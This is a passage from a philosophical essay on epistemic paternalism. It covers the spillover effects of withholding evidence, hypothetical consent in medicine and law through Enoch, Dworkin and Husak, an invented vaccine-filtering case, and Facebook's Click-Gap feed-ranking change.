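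Mustard was right about the murder and may have been right about Peacock's bias, but he wrongly assumed that the fact he withheld was relevant to only one question. The same fact can support opposite conclusions for two people with different background information, so Mustard would have needed to know Peacock's total evidence to predict the effect of withholding it.

#### What specialists don't know

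Scientists who address the public seldom know their audience that well, especially on political subjects. Joshi cites research showing that American partisans overestimate how extreme their opponents' views are. The people most active in trying to persuade others are more likely to make this mistake. Experts can misjudge individuals too. In a 1961 survey that Moore describes, about 90 percent of doctors said they would choose not to tell cancer patients their diagnosis, partly because they feared, without evidence, that the patients would kill themselves.

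The interferer must understand both her audience and every field in which the evidence matters. Expertise is narrow, but deciding how best to respond to climate change involves economics and politics as well as physics and chemistry. A specialist who considers only her own field can't tell how her omission will affect the others, and if she tries to work it out, she has to make judgements outside her expertise. Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, made such a judgement when he claimed that high doses of vitamin C could cure cancer, which the evidence did not support.

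Joshi gives a simplified climate example. A conservative suspects that climate activism is an excuse for regulation, so a communicator tells her about the jobs and exports that green industries will create. She comes to accept that humans are changing the climate, but also to believe that climate policy will cost little or nothing, which is false if it requires some sacrifice of economic growth. The communicator framed the issue rather than hiding a study, so the example also counts against some of McKenna's methods. A true message can produce a spillover if it leads people to assume something false about what it leaves out.

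Someone with broader expertise might avoid the problem, but Joshi doubts that such people are common. Philip Tetlock's studies found that experts on world politics predicted events no better than laypeople. The better forecasters were more humble and less willing to give yes-or-no answers, so the people most eager to correct the public may be the least qualified to do it. Tetlock's findings are a good reason for caution about predictions of the effects of a carbon tax in 2050, but a much weaker reason to doubt specialists on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet, because that is not a political forecast.

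#### Could spillovers be good?

Withholding evidence could also improve someone's other beliefs by accident. Joshi replies that people generally interpret evidence well, for example by inferring rain from wet streets and sadness from tears. If so, withholding evidence from them will usually make their other beliefs worse, even if they would have misread it on the one question that worries the interferer.

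He adds a moral reason. An artist who paints a beautiful mural and pours the leftover paint into a lake is still responsible for polluting it. Likewise, if Peacock never tells the police about Scarlett, and they arrest an innocent Mrs White and she is convicted, Mustard is partly to blame. It is less clear that blame should affect a calculation that counts only truths, where losing one truth and gaining another of equal importance would cancel out.

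Joshi thinks withholding evidence is sometimes justified. A mathematics teacher can safely simplify long division, because the effects are unlikely to spread beyond arithmetic. He also accepts that judges may keep evidence from jurors, since a juror's other beliefs matter little compared with the verdict and she can look into whatever she likes after the trial. But to keep the public from learning about an awkward climate study, scientists would have to hide it indefinitely.

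### What people want to find out

An interferer needs to know what people want to learn as well as what they already believe. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, points out that what people want to learn changes as they learn more. He imagines someone who goes to a library to read about the Vietnam War. A well-informed bystander hides an unreliable book before she reaches the shelf. Hiding it may help her if she wants a sound history of the war. But she might have become interested in war photography, or in the battles her father fought in, and the book could have been a good place to start on an interest like these. If the bystander had asked her what she was looking for, he would have been assisting her instead of interfering.

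This is awkward for Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij, because both hold that a true belief benefits someone only to the extent that she is interested in the question it answers. They can say that some questions, plausibly including what causes climate change, should interest everyone. Simpson accepts that there may be such questions, but people have limited time and attention. Even if everyone should learn something about Covid-19, it is still unclear how much they should learn, or whether a particular person would do better today to think through what she already knows.

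Simpson's example of drug education comes close to a spillover. Ahlstrom-Vij had suggested that pupils might draw more accurate conclusions from the simple message that all drugs are bad than from a full, complicated account. Simpson suspects that simplified lessons have left many people with false beliefs about marijuana, and also about alcohol and prescription painkillers, which the lessons present as safe by comparison. He gives no data, and Ahlstrom-Vij himself called the question empirical.

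### Who could do it for a whole population?

Even a scientist who chose every word perfectly would have to compete with false claims. During April 2020 there were more than a hundred incidents in the UK in which people damaged 5G phone towers or harassed telecom workers, because of a theory that the towers spread Covid-19. Aird (2022), in *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, considers whether someone should remove such claims from public view, by deleting posts or banning the people who spread them. He argues as follows:

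1. There is some reason to use these measures, because they seem to work.
2. Whoever uses them should be well placed to act reliably in the interests of people's beliefs.
3. Only governments and large companies have the power to use them widely enough.
4. Governments and large companies are not well placed in this way.

Aird concludes that nobody can properly use the measures, and so nobody can effectively combat the false beliefs.

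In support of the first premise, he cites Chiou and Tucker's finding that sharing of fake news articles on Facebook fell by 75 percent after the company banned advertising by fake news sites. This drop in sharing doesn't show that anyone's beliefs became more accurate. For the fourth premise, he points out that social media companies profit from keeping users on their sites, and that false stories on Twitter were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than true ones. Governments have also misled people, as when some used manipulated evidence to justify the Iraq War.

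A defender could object that a government that silences its critics isn't trying to improve anyone's beliefs, so its conduct doesn't count against epistemic paternalism. Aird replies that the government would have this power only because someone had created it for paternalistic reasons.

Aird's conclusion is still too strong. A court might review each removal, for example, and prebunking doesn't require anyone to delete anything. He also suggests that trustworthy institutions would hardly need these powers, because there would be fewer conspiracy theories about them. But the emails of 2009 led many people to suspect fraud where there was none. Even so, Aird's fourth premise is a serious problem for John, since a public body that may withhold findings for good reasons can also withhold them to hide its own mistakes.

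### Counting the costs

A defender of the truth-based view can accept nearly all of this. Anyone who judges interference by its effect on people's beliefs should already be counting spillovers, lost trust and abuses of power against it. Honesty also does harm if it leaves millions of people with a false belief that a small omission would have corrected. Joshi himself says that the risk of a spillover is a reason against interfering that other reasons may outweigh.

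Suppose Mustard addresses a crowd instead of one person. Everyone gains 0.3 on the question of the murder, but only those who, like Peacock, know about Scarlett's job and debts lose 0.6 on the question of the fraud. If a share *p* of the crowd knows about them, and both questions matter equally, the average change is 0.3 − 0.6*p*. Mustard therefore improves the crowd's beliefs on average as long as fewer than half of them know about the job and debts.

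This reply saves the truth-based defence in principle but makes it much harder to apply. Mustard has no idea what *p* is, because he doesn't know that the other facts exist. If even one person in the crowd ends up worse off, he fails Ahlstrom-Vij's burden-of-proof condition, which requires that everyone very probably benefit. A defender would have to return to the weaker requirement of a net gain across the group.

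The interference must also do better than the alternatives. One alternative is to mention the misleading evidence and explain that researchers have already taken it into account. Joshi recommends this because it guides people without hiding anything. A climate panel could compare the two approaches before deciding to conceal a disagreement. It could show one group of volunteers a united front and another the full range of estimates with an explanation, then ask both groups about flood defences and insurance as well as sea-level rise. The test would reveal only the spillovers that the panel thought to ask about.

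## Treating an unconscious patient: what hypothetical consent can justify

A climate panel that hides a disagreement can't ask the public for permission, because asking would reveal it. The panel could argue instead that people would agree if they could be asked. Doctors use the same argument for patients who can't speak. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes a patient who arrives unconscious at an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent for this, and she can't give it. But she surely would have agreed if she had been awake, and this seems to make it permissible to treat her.

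Wennberg (2003), in *Modeling Hypothetical Consent*, traces the importance of hypothetical consent arguments in political philosophy back to at least the seventeenth century, and also finds them in medical ethics and court opinions. Defenders of epistemic paternalism need to know whether such arguments can justify interfering with people who are conscious.

### An agreement that nobody made

Enoch finds two objections in the literature. One is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which can't quench thirst. If a man borrows his neighbour's ladder with permission, the neighbour can't complain, but if he borrows it without asking, it doesn't seem to help that the neighbour would have said yes in better circumstances.

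The other objection is that hypothetical consent is superfluous. Enoch sets it out in steps, which run as follows for the unconscious patient:

1. The transfusion is permissible because she would have consented to it.
2. She would have consented because of certain reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of another, and that holds because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
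4. So the transfusion is permissible because of her reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does nothing to justify it.

Enoch accepts the argument as far as the conclusion that her reasons make the transfusion permissible, but denies that her hypothetical consent therefore does nothing. He compares consent to solubility. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. A biologist explaining why cells absorb the substance may do better to cite its solubility than its particular structure, because the other structures would have had the same effect. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she feared death, obeyed doctors or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible whichever of these reasons she had, then what matters is that she would have agreed. Actual consent works the same way, since a surgeon needs to know that a patient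 agrees but seldom needs to know why.

This reply shows only that hypothetical consent could matter. Enoch thinks it works better for some imagined conditions than for others. If we ask what a patient would agree to if she were conscious, we leave her reasons up to her. It is more doubtful to appeal to what someone would agree to if he were rational, because that may amount to asking what there is good reason to do.

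### Having the say and living by one's own commitments

Enoch changes the example to show that what the patient would want matters. In the new version, the unconscious woman is a Christian Scientist with a strong religious commitment to refusing transfusions. Neither she nor the original patient has consented, and Enoch stipulates that survival would be equally good for both. He isn't sure that doctors must let the Christian Scientist die, but he is sure that treating her is more problematic than treating the original patient.

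He then adds a man who is terrified of needles. This man would also have refused if awake, yet it seems fine to treat him while he is unconscious. So asking what each patient would have said isn't enough. Asking what they would have said if rational doesn't help either, because Enoch stipulates that rationality would have rid the man of his fear and the woman of her religion.

According to Enoch, the two refusals differ in how they fit into each person's life. The man may well see his fear as something that happens to him and wish it didn't influence what he does. The woman wants to refuse transfusions, wants to go on wanting this, and sees it as part of who she is, so giving her one would be an assault on her self. Enoch uses the term *nonalienation* for the concern that people should be able to live by their own deep commitments.

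People also care about having the final say, even when nothing deep is at stake. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt at dinner even when he insists. None of his deep commitments involves salt, but it's his dinner and his decision. Bullock based her objection to epistemic paternalism on this concern for sovereignty.

| Patient | Is sovereignty at stake? | Is nonalienation at stake? |
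|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, would have agreed | Hardly | No |
| Unconscious, afraid of needles | Hardly | No |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Hardly | Yes |
| Conscious, refuses from fear of needles | Yes | No |
| Conscious Christian Scientist, refuses | Yes | Yes |

Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation. If doctors treat someone as she would have wanted, setting aside any desires she disowns, her life still follows her own commitments. But hypothetical consent can't satisfy the concern for sovereignty. If someone has made a decision that was his to make, it doesn't matter that he would have decided otherwise under other conditions. For this reason Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can't make a state's authority legitimate, even if the state is a dictatorship that happens to suit everyone's deep commitments.

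Perhaps only the patient's commitments matter, and hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. Enoch tests this with an unconscious man who is deeply committed to Christian Science but would have given in to the fear of death and asked for the transfusion. His commitments count against treating him, but his hypothetical consent counts in favour. Enoch finds the case unclear and suggests that both may matter. He would not mind much if only commitments mattered, because a defender of hypothetical consent can get most of what she wants from them. That seems right, and it makes the position less mysterious, since it relies on commitments the patient actually has.

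#### Do the reasons for asking carry over?

Hospitals apply similar reasoning through the *substituted judgment standard*, which requires whoever decides for an incapacitated patient to choose as the patient would have chosen if competent. As Nagasawa notes in *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals*, courts regularly use it when a surrogate asks to end life support for someone in a vegetative state. Its defenders usually say it protects the patient's autonomy.

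Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, doubt that hypothetical consent can replace actual consent. They argue that the usual reasons for letting people choose don't apply to choices nobody makes. One reason is that making one's own decisions can feel good, but a patient in a permanent vegetative state feels nothing. Another is that children learn to run their lives by making choices, whereas an unconscious patient learns nothing from a choice somebody else attributes to her. They also object that the hypothetical consent standard doesn't specify how competent to imagine the patient, though competence comes in degrees, or which values to give her.

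Broström and Johansson's argument is more compatible with Enoch's than it looks. They discuss autonomy as making one's own choices, and mention only in passing the "rather elusive" idea of letting someone's deepest values guide decisions about her. Enoch's nonalienation is a version of that idea. He could agree that the value of choosing disappears when nobody chooses, and still hold that it matters whether other people treat the patient as her commitments require. Their complaint about unspecified conditions is harder to answer, and more serious when the decision is about what someone should believe.

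### Insurance against one's own lapses

Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism*, from the early 1970s, gives an older version of the consent-based defence, which concerns laws rather than patients. He begins with a case of actual consent. Odysseus knows that the Sirens' song will enchant him, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. They may then refuse to untie him. Most paternalistic laws don't rest on such a request, but Dworkin argues that people who know they are sometimes ignorant, irrational or weak-willed would find it prudent to take out "social insurance policies". They would let elected representatives protect them in certain limited ways, without having to approve each measure themselves.

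Such an agreement would allow almost any interference, so Dworkin considers what limits rational people would set. He thinks they would accept protection against dangerous decisions that can't be reversed, such as taking an addictive drug. They would also accept a waiting period before a decision like suicide, which people often make when they can't think calmly. They would not accept a ban on mountaineering, because some people build their lives around it.

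They would also insist on two principles, because they know how ignorant and ill-intentioned lawmakers can be. The authorities must prove with strong evidence that the danger is real, and if they can achieve the same end without restricting liberty, they must do so, even at great expense.

These limits leave little room for withholding evidence. Dworkin distinguishes a smoker who doesn't know how dangerous smoking is from one who knows but gives the danger too little weight because it's remote. He would educate and warn the first, and would consider restricting only the second. A juror who overreacts to a criminal record resembles the second smoker, but many people with false beliefs about science just lack information, and Dworkin's remedy is to give them more. Even when people misjudge evidence, we would have to explain why it misleads rather than hide it, if explaining worked as well.

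Dworkin asks what fully rational people would accept, whereas Donald VanDeVeer, in *Paternalistic Intervention* (1986), asks what the particular person would accept. Roughly, his principle permits an interference that wrongs nobody else if this person would validly consent to it, supposing that she knew the relevant circumstances and that nothing seriously impaired her usual ability to deliberate. She keeps her own values, however eccentric. The principle therefore does not permit treating the unconscious Christian Scientist, though a standard of full rationality might, by ruling out her religion. VanDeVeer's principle fits Enoch's cases better, but the relevant circumstances have to include facts, so anyone applying it must decide what the facts are.

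#### Husak's doubts

Douglas Husak, in a chapter of *New Perspectives on Paternalism and Health Care* (Schramme 2015), tentatively argues that consent has nothing to do with whether paternalism is justified. His main example is Billy, a four-year-old who eats his ice cream and leaves his vegetables. Billy's father withholds the ice cream until the vegetables are gone, and Billy protests. Husak thinks the father is clearly justified, for five reasons: the restriction is small, health is worth pursuing, the method will probably work, Billy is badly placed to decide for himself, and a father is the right person to interfere.

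Dworkin suggested that parents bet on their children's later approval. Husak replies that Billy's father has to decide tonight, and that his decision would be no less justified if Billy grew up too stubborn to appreciate it or died before he could. Husak adds that welcoming something afterwards isn't the same as consenting to it. A man whose wife leaves him may later be glad because he has met someone he loves more, but he never consented to her leaving.

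Husak allows that rational people might consent to paternalism whenever it meets his five criteria, but then one could apply the criteria directly. Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, is more critical of consent-based arguments for "hard" paternalism, which overrides the choices of people who are acting substantially autonomously. He finds that most of these arguments are either incoherent or have no moral force, and that the few exceptions rely on the benefit to the person. He wants policymakers to weigh that benefit openly against the loss of liberty. His dissertation, *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (Pope 2002), had proposed seven conditions for doing so, including strong evidence, a significant harm to prevent and no morally preferable alternative that restricts autonomy less.

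Husak and Pope are persuasive when the imagined person is simply rational, but less so about Enoch's two unconscious patients, who would benefit equally from a transfusion. If only benefit mattered, rather than consent, doctors would have no more reason to hesitate over treating one than the other.

### A juror and a parent who distrusts vaccines

Unlike the patient, people whose beliefs others want to improve are usually conscious, so their sovereignty is at stake. Courts could ask jurors whether they accept the exclusion of criminal records from evidence, and a juror who wants to reach the right verdict might well say yes.

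Suppose that Ruth distrusts the measles vaccine. Her search engine, at a health ministry's request and without telling her, leaves out stories by parents who think the vaccine harmed their children. The stories are sincere but misleading, since some children will fall ill soon after a vaccination by coincidence. The ministry may also want to protect other people's children from measles, but that reason doesn't depend on what Ruth would agree to. Would she accept the filter?

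Whether she would consent to the filter depends partly on what her distrust means to her. She may want to vaccinate her son, but read the stories late at night and wish she could stop. Her distrust is then like a fear of needles, and the filter would help her live as she wants. Or she may have spent ten years campaigning against vaccine manufacturers, and see herself as someone who looks at what officials ignore. A secret filter would then conflict with a commitment central to her life, however much it improved her beliefs about measles.

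Hypothetical consent does not justify the ministry's filter in either case. The anxious Ruth is awake, so the ministry could offer her the filter. If she accepted, using it would not be paternalistic. If she had already said that she wanted to see everything, she would be in Enoch's position at dinner, and the ministry could not answer her with a claim about what she would say under better conditions.

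The ministry might reply that Ruth has neither agreed nor refused. People do rely on hypothetical consent in minor matters. In Enoch's example, someone gently touches a sleeping passenger to wake him at the last stop, because he would presumably want to be woken. But the passenger learns at once what has happened and can object. Ruth never finds out about the filter, so she can't accept or refuse it. Hypothetical consent might still justify small choices that every speaker has to make, such as which of two studies to describe first.

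### What does the imagined person already believe?

The ministry also needs to describe the Ruth whose consent it is claiming. This leads to what we can call the *idealisation problem*, because it concerns how far to improve the imagined person:

1. Whether Ruth would consent to the filter depends on what the imagined Ruth believes about the vaccine.
2. If she knows the truth, she will approve of the filter because it leads people to the truth. Her consent then repeats the verdict of the truth-based defence.
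3. If she keeps her present beliefs, she will expect the filter to mislead her, and may well refuse.
4. So her hypothetical consent either adds nothing to the truth-based defence or can't be relied on.

An informed Ruth would not necessarily approve of the filter. She has no use for it herself, so the question is what she would want for her less informed self. She might think the filter would improve the less informed Ruth's beliefs but still object to the secrecy, or prefer that a doctor argue with that Ruth instead. She might even want the filter only if the less informed Ruth didn't mind. Enoch makes a similar point about sex, where someone's better-informed self would presumably want others to respect an actual refusal. Requiring the consent of an informed self can therefore rule out some interferences that the truth-based defence would permit.

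But hypothetical consent provides no independent check on the facts. The ministry decides what the imagined Ruth knows, so she shares its opinion of the vaccine. If the ministry were wrong about some other drug, it would imagine patients who shared its mistake and consented just as readily. The unconscious patient is different because the doctors need to learn her values, and they can check what they believe about them against her family's account or a card in her wallet. Ruth's family can report how much she hates being managed, but the ministry wouldn't let them decide whether vaccines are safe.

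Hypothetical consent seems to work when someone is mistaken about a plain fact. In another of Enoch's examples, a man is about to step onto an unstable bridge, and a bystander who doesn't speak his language holds him back. The man would have agreed to this if he had known the bridge was unstable. Here, too, the bystander supplies the fact, but an interpreter will arrive soon, and the man can then look at the bridge and decide for himself. The bystander is relying on consent he expects to receive within minutes. By contrast, the ministry has already told Ruth that the vaccine is safe, and she didn't believe it. Its filter also removes some of the material she would use to check.

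#### Agreeing to a policy without knowing one's own errors

Dworkin's idea of insurance suggests a position between these extremes. In this version, Ruth knows that people often misjudge medical evidence and that she is probably wrong about some medical questions, but she doesn't know which, and she isn't told that the vaccine is safe. Would she agree to let a panel of experts filter misleading evidence on any question it considers settled?

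She might. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people left to themselves would reach the right answer on 80 of every 100 such questions, and that under the filter they would believe whatever the panel believes, which is right on 95. The policy reduces their errors from 20 to 5. But an error under the filter may last longer, because the filter hides evidence that could expose it. If each of these errors does *k* times as much damage as an ordinary one, the policy is worth accepting only if 5*k* is less than 20, so *k* must be less than 4.

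Ruth gives this consent without knowing the truth-based verdict on vaccines, so it would not simply repeat that verdict. She can also add conditions, such as a published list of the questions the panel has filtered, or a review every few years.

Her answer depends on how far she trusts the panel, though. If she thinks it would be right on only 60 of the 100 questions, she expects 40 errors instead of 20 and should refuse unless errors under the filter do less than half the usual damage. The real Ruth distrusts the sort of people who would sit on the panel. The ministry can correct her estimate of their reliability in the imagined case, but she and the ministry disagree about that too, so the idealisation problem arises again over the panel's reliability.

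A vaguer policy would hide the disagreement without removing it. Ruth and her doctor would both support removing false medical claims, but she would expect the policy to remove her doctor's claims, so they agree only on its wording. To carry out the policy, someone must decide which claims are false, and Ruth hasn't agreed to let the ministry do that.

The juror avoids this difficulty in two ways. The rule she accepts identifies a *kind* of evidence, so a judge can apply it without first deciding whether the defendant is guilty. She also accepts it before she has an opinion about the case, since courts try to keep people who have already made up their minds off the jury. A rule about vaccines could also identify a kind of evidence. For instance, a search engine could give less prominence to all stories about single patients, including those about unvaccinated children who died of measles.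 Someone with no view about vaccines could apply this rule, and Ruth might accept it if she agreed that single stories mislead people in both directions. The ministry would lose some of its most moving material, and it would have to show that the rule made people's beliefs more accurate.

The second feature is harder to copy, since Ruth already has a view and may suspect that the ministry chose this kind of evidence because her side relies on it more. General policies therefore have the best claim to people's consent on questions where they haven't yet taken a side. This is a real limit, because the people a ministry most wants to reach have usually taken one.

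#### Could she come to agree by thinking it over?

Some defenders of paternalism appeal to a person's "true self", meaning the values that are most deeply hers, or to an "ideal self" with a fuller imagination or more coherent values. Recent work on this idea separates two questions about the standard others use to judge her choice mistaken. The first is whether the standard comes from her own values or from elsewhere, such as her society's attitudes. The second is whether she could come to recognise its authority by deliberating, rather than through a conversion that bypasses her reasoning.

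In a medical case from this work, a riding accident leaves a father of three paralysed and unable to breathe unaided. A few days later, while fully competent, he asks his doctors to disconnect the ventilator. Two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse for now, because the man isn't judging by the values he has long lived by. Refusing on that ground is easier to justify than imposing someone else's values on him. It is easier still if he could come to see for himself that his earlier values should guide him, since the doctors would then be respecting his authority over what he really wants. If he still wants to die after a long time to talk it through, they should accept that this is what he wants.

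If we appeal to Ruth's true self, she should at least be able to reach the view we attribute to her from what she now believes. Without this requirement, the appeal can justify almost anything, because she has no way to dispute what others say about her true self. A ministry could announce that her true self trusts the ministry. In the case of the measles vaccine, Ruth can perhaps meet the requirement. If she trusts her doctor about antibiotics because of clinical trials, she already accepts a method that supports the vaccine.

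The filter raises a difficulty that the paralysed man's doctors don't face. Keeping him on the ventilator leaves him free to think about his decision and gives him more time to do it, whereas a filter changes the evidence Ruth would think with. If after a year of filtered searches she comes to trust the vaccine and approve of the filter, the filter has helped to produce her approval, and a misleading filter might have done the same.

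The test is therefore what she would conclude after seeing everything, including the stories the ministry wants to hide and what investigators found about them. If she would still refuse, the ministry can't claim to be following her own standard, and if she would agree, somebody could take her through the evidence instead. The ministry might say that it can't do this for millions of parents, and that the filter is a cheap substitute for conversations that would have succeeded. That defence is intelligible, but under Dworkin's second principle, expense doesn't justify restricting people when a method that leaves them free would work. The ministry could also test its prediction by first having the conversation with a few hundred parents.

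### Holding people to what they agreed

Getting someone's actual consent in advance is the cleanest way to avoid the idealisation problem, though the case is difficult if she has since changed her mind.

Most American states with legal gambling have set up self-exclusion programmes, in which a gambler asks casinos to turn him away. In New Jersey he can choose a year, five years or life, and can't withdraw the request during that time. Husak imagines that Smith, who signed up for life, comes back years later and tells the manager that he has overcome his problem and wants to place a modest bet. Jones has an identical gambling history but never signed anything. Husak thinks the manager should treat them alike. He accepts that Smith's signature may be evidence that he has a problem, shift the burden of proof, and entitle others to argue with him more insistently, but he doesn't think it makes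 excluding Smith permissible by itself.

Husak rejects Joel Feinberg's view that a fully voluntary earlier choice must prevail if the person renounced the right to revoke it. People predict their own future wishes badly. Young adults often say they would rather die than live with a severe disability, but many who become disabled want very much to live. This is a good argument against holding Smith to his signature for life, but it doesn't show that the signature counts for nothing, since Smith has at least made a choice about the matter once and nobody has ever asked Jones. Husak himself has misgivings, and suggests that signing up may create a special relationship that gives the casino a standing to interfere with Smith that it lacks with Jones.

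Advance consent raises the same question about evidence. Suppose a juror agrees before a trial not to learn about the defendant's record, then demands to see it halfway through. The judge has good reason to hold her to the agreement, because the defendant has relied on the rule and the trial will soon be over. But if the anxious version of Ruth asks her search engine in January to hide vaccine stories for a year and wants them back in March, nobody else has relied on her request, and she may have since learned something that makes her doubt the filter. A lock for the whole year would hold her to her least informed judgement. If the stories came back the moment she asked, though, the filter would fail on the nights she wanted it for. Dworkin's waiting period, which would return the stories a few days after she asked, would suit her better.

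## Changing a social media feed: whether users approve on reflection

Ruth's filtered search engine is invented, but in April 2019 Facebook made a comparable change to its News Feed, the personalised list of posts each user sees. It began to rank links lower if they led to websites it suspected of low quality, and it did this for every user without asking them. Rosen and Lyons (2019) announced the change for the company in *Remove, Reduce, Inform* and called it Click-Gap.

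Click-Gap compares the traffic a website gets from Facebook with its standing on the rest of the internet. In *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, Donohue (2023) contrasts the *New York Times*, which has a small gap because people reach it by many routes, with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that runs online influence operations. The agency wrote articles to attract clicks on Facebook and had few readers elsewhere, so its gap was large and its links would move down the feed.

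Click-Gap does not check whether an article is true, so it could demote an honest newsletter whose readers all come from Facebook. Donohue accepts that it may favour mainstream news over small publications. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 websites are of poor quality, and that Click-Gap demotes 70 of them along with 5 percent of the 900 good ones. Of the 115 sites it demotes, 45, or 39 percent, are good. Users might still end up with more accurate beliefs overall, but someone can approve of demoting fake news without approving of demoting these good sites too.

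Facebook also had measures stronger and weaker than Click-Gap, which makes some links harder to come across but doesn't correct anything. It removed posts that broke its rules, though Fortune (2019) reported that it did not remove information just for being false, with exceptions such as misinformation about elections. It also gave people extra information. *Facebook's Alternative Facts* quotes the executive Sheryl Sandberg explaining in 2018 that the company showed related articles next to posts that fact-checkers had flagged.

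### A change that nobody could reasonably reject

In *Epistemic Paternalism Online* (2020), Castro, Pham and Rubel argue that Click-Gap is paternalistic and permissible. They start with two other changes that Facebook made without asking anyone. In 2018 it stopped apps from reading the events in users' accounts, which made it harder to copy events into a calendar but protected other people's private information. In 2012 it ran an experiment on 689,003 users, hiding cheerful posts from some and gloomy posts from others to see whether moods spread.

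Castro and colleagues think the first change was fine and the second was wrong. Under their test, which is inspired by Scanlon's later moral philosophy, a change is permissible if it exposes nobody to treatment they could reasonably reject. The loss of a calendar feature is minor, and there was a good reason for it. The experiment used people without giving them a chance to agree, and Facebook ran it mostly out of curiosity, when it could have asked for volunteers.

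Their defence of Click-Gap runs as follows:

1. Click-Gap does not harm users.
2. It affects them without their consent but does not *use* them, because Facebook doesn't need their participation to achieve its aim.
3. It leaves them free to post and follow whatever they did before.
4. It respects their autonomy, because people generally want accurate beliefs and would endorse the ones they form with less misinformation around.
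5. There are weighty reasons for it, since false stories about vaccines lead to illness.
6. So nobody could reasonably reject it.

*Epistemic Paternalism and Social Media* (Rubel, Castro and Pham 2021) gives a later version of the argument and concludes that everyone affected "could reasonably endorse" the policy. This standard is weaker than the one the consent-based defence uses, because people could reasonably endorse many arrangements that they would refuse. The fourth step also concerns the beliefs users end up with rather than how they got them. A user might be glad to believe that vaccines are safe and still object to how Facebook led them to believe it. Donohue makes the related complaint that if accurate beliefs were all that autonomy required, a company could respect people's autonomy by making sure they never heard anything false.

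Rubel and colleagues consider users who are sceptical of the medical establishment. They argue that Click-Gap is too gentle to change the minds of dogmatic users and helps open-minded ones find the truth. This leaves out open-minded people who choose to read small websites because they think large newspapers miss things. If the sites are good, Click-Gap makes these readers worse off by their own standards. And if dogmatic users are unaffected, the whole benefit has to come from people whose beliefs Click-Gap does change, so their approval is what matters.

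Castro and colleagues do not think Click-Gap limits anyone's liberty. They call it paternalistic only because they adopt a broader definition, which they illustrate with a mother who buys her son a smoke alarm because she expects him to refuse if she offers. But Jackson counts controlling the order of evidence as a form of interference, and order matters more in a feed than in a courtroom. A juror hears all the evidence, whatever its order, but someone with a thousand posts waiting may look at only the first forty and never see a link in nine-hundredth place.

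### Somebody has to choose an order

A *nudge* steers people's choices by changing how their options are presented, without taking any away. Defenders of nudges often argue that no presentation is neutral. A cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at eye level. A feed likewise has to show posts in some order, and users can hardly complain just because Facebook chose one.

Donohue agrees that no particular order of posts is a moral baseline. The company's earlier decisions had already shaped the feed that Click-Gap altered. One update had favoured posts that kept people on the site longer, which helped professionally made videos. Another, in 2018, had favoured posts that people reacted to, which helped viral memes and divisive material. It would be odd to demand users' consent for a change meant to reduce misinformation if they had no say over the changes that may have helped it spread.

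A company has to show posts in some order, but it can choose one without aiming to change what people believe. It could show the newest posts first or let users decide. Facebook has offered a choice of feeds since 2022, so it no longer has to pick a single order for everyone.

The argument also works better for recommendations than for posts that people have asked to see. Rosen and Lyons describe a rule on Instagram, which Facebook owns, that lets a sexually suggestive post reach the account's followers but says it may not appear on the page that recommends posts from strangers. Instagram has to choose which strangers' posts to recommend, but it doesn't have to hide posts from people who chose to follow the account.

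The nudge argument does not apply to labels, because a post can appear without one. But labels need less justification, since the post stays where it was and the reader gets more information. A label can still mislead readers if it is wrong, or if they assume that somebody has checked every post without one. Rubel and colleagues discuss an even gentler idea, a button that would show conservatives what liberals see in their feeds and show liberals what conservatives see. Anyone who changed their mind after pressing it would have done so by considering reasons, though Rubel and colleagues concede that many people would never press it.

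The argument doesn't excuse removal either, because a platform can always leave a post up. Removal needs a separate justification, such as a law or a danger to other people. Donohue suggests that removing illegal posts would not be paternalistic, since it isn't up to users whether to see them. Demotion needs the same kind of justification once a post is so far down that only people who already know about it will find it.

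### Who should have a say

Donohue thinks the debate about paternalism is a distraction. If Click-Gap were suspect because it aimed to improve users' beliefs, a company could escape criticism by not caring about its users, which would be terrible advice to give it. Facebook's motives were probably mixed anyway. Donohue holds that the real worry about paternalism is that someone makes a decision that belongs to somebody else. A mother may insist that her son wear a coat in freezing weather, but the colour is normally up to him.

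On this view the News Feed belongs partly to the company and partly to everyone else, because users helped to build it, many have no other way to reach certain friends or customers, and it is large enough to influence a whole society. Donohue concludes that users have no complaint about Click-Gap in particular, but do have one about how little control they have over the feed in general.

This resembles Bullock's appeal to sovereignty, except that the decision is shared. It also suggests an obvious remedy, letting people switch Click-Gap off. Donohue is sceptical because that could defeat the purpose of reducing misinformation. That depends on whom the policy is meant to help. If Facebook wants to improve a user's beliefs for her own sake, she can decline the help. If it wants to protect other people's children from measles, letting her opt out may defeat the purpose. But then the policy isn't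 paternalistic towards her, and Facebook would have to show that the policy prevents illness. Castro and colleagues' main evidence is the fall in sharing that Aird also cites, but that fall followed Facebook's earlier advertising ban, not Click-Gap. Donohue also raises the possibility that elected officials or regulators, rather than Facebook's parent company, Meta, should decide which social goals justify changing the feed.

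### What approval in surveys can show

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging, say that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) applies this standard to three kinds of case. Some people already want what the nudge helps them get, like a heart patient who is glad of text messages reminding him to take his pills. Others lack self-control and welcome help, like a smoker who quits after seeing graphic pictures on the packet. But some people would be content whichever way they were nudged, so their judgement can't be used to choose between nudges.

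Facebook users probably include all three kinds of people. Some want reliable news but have no time to check sources, some regret clicking on sensational headlines, and others would be equally happy with either feed.

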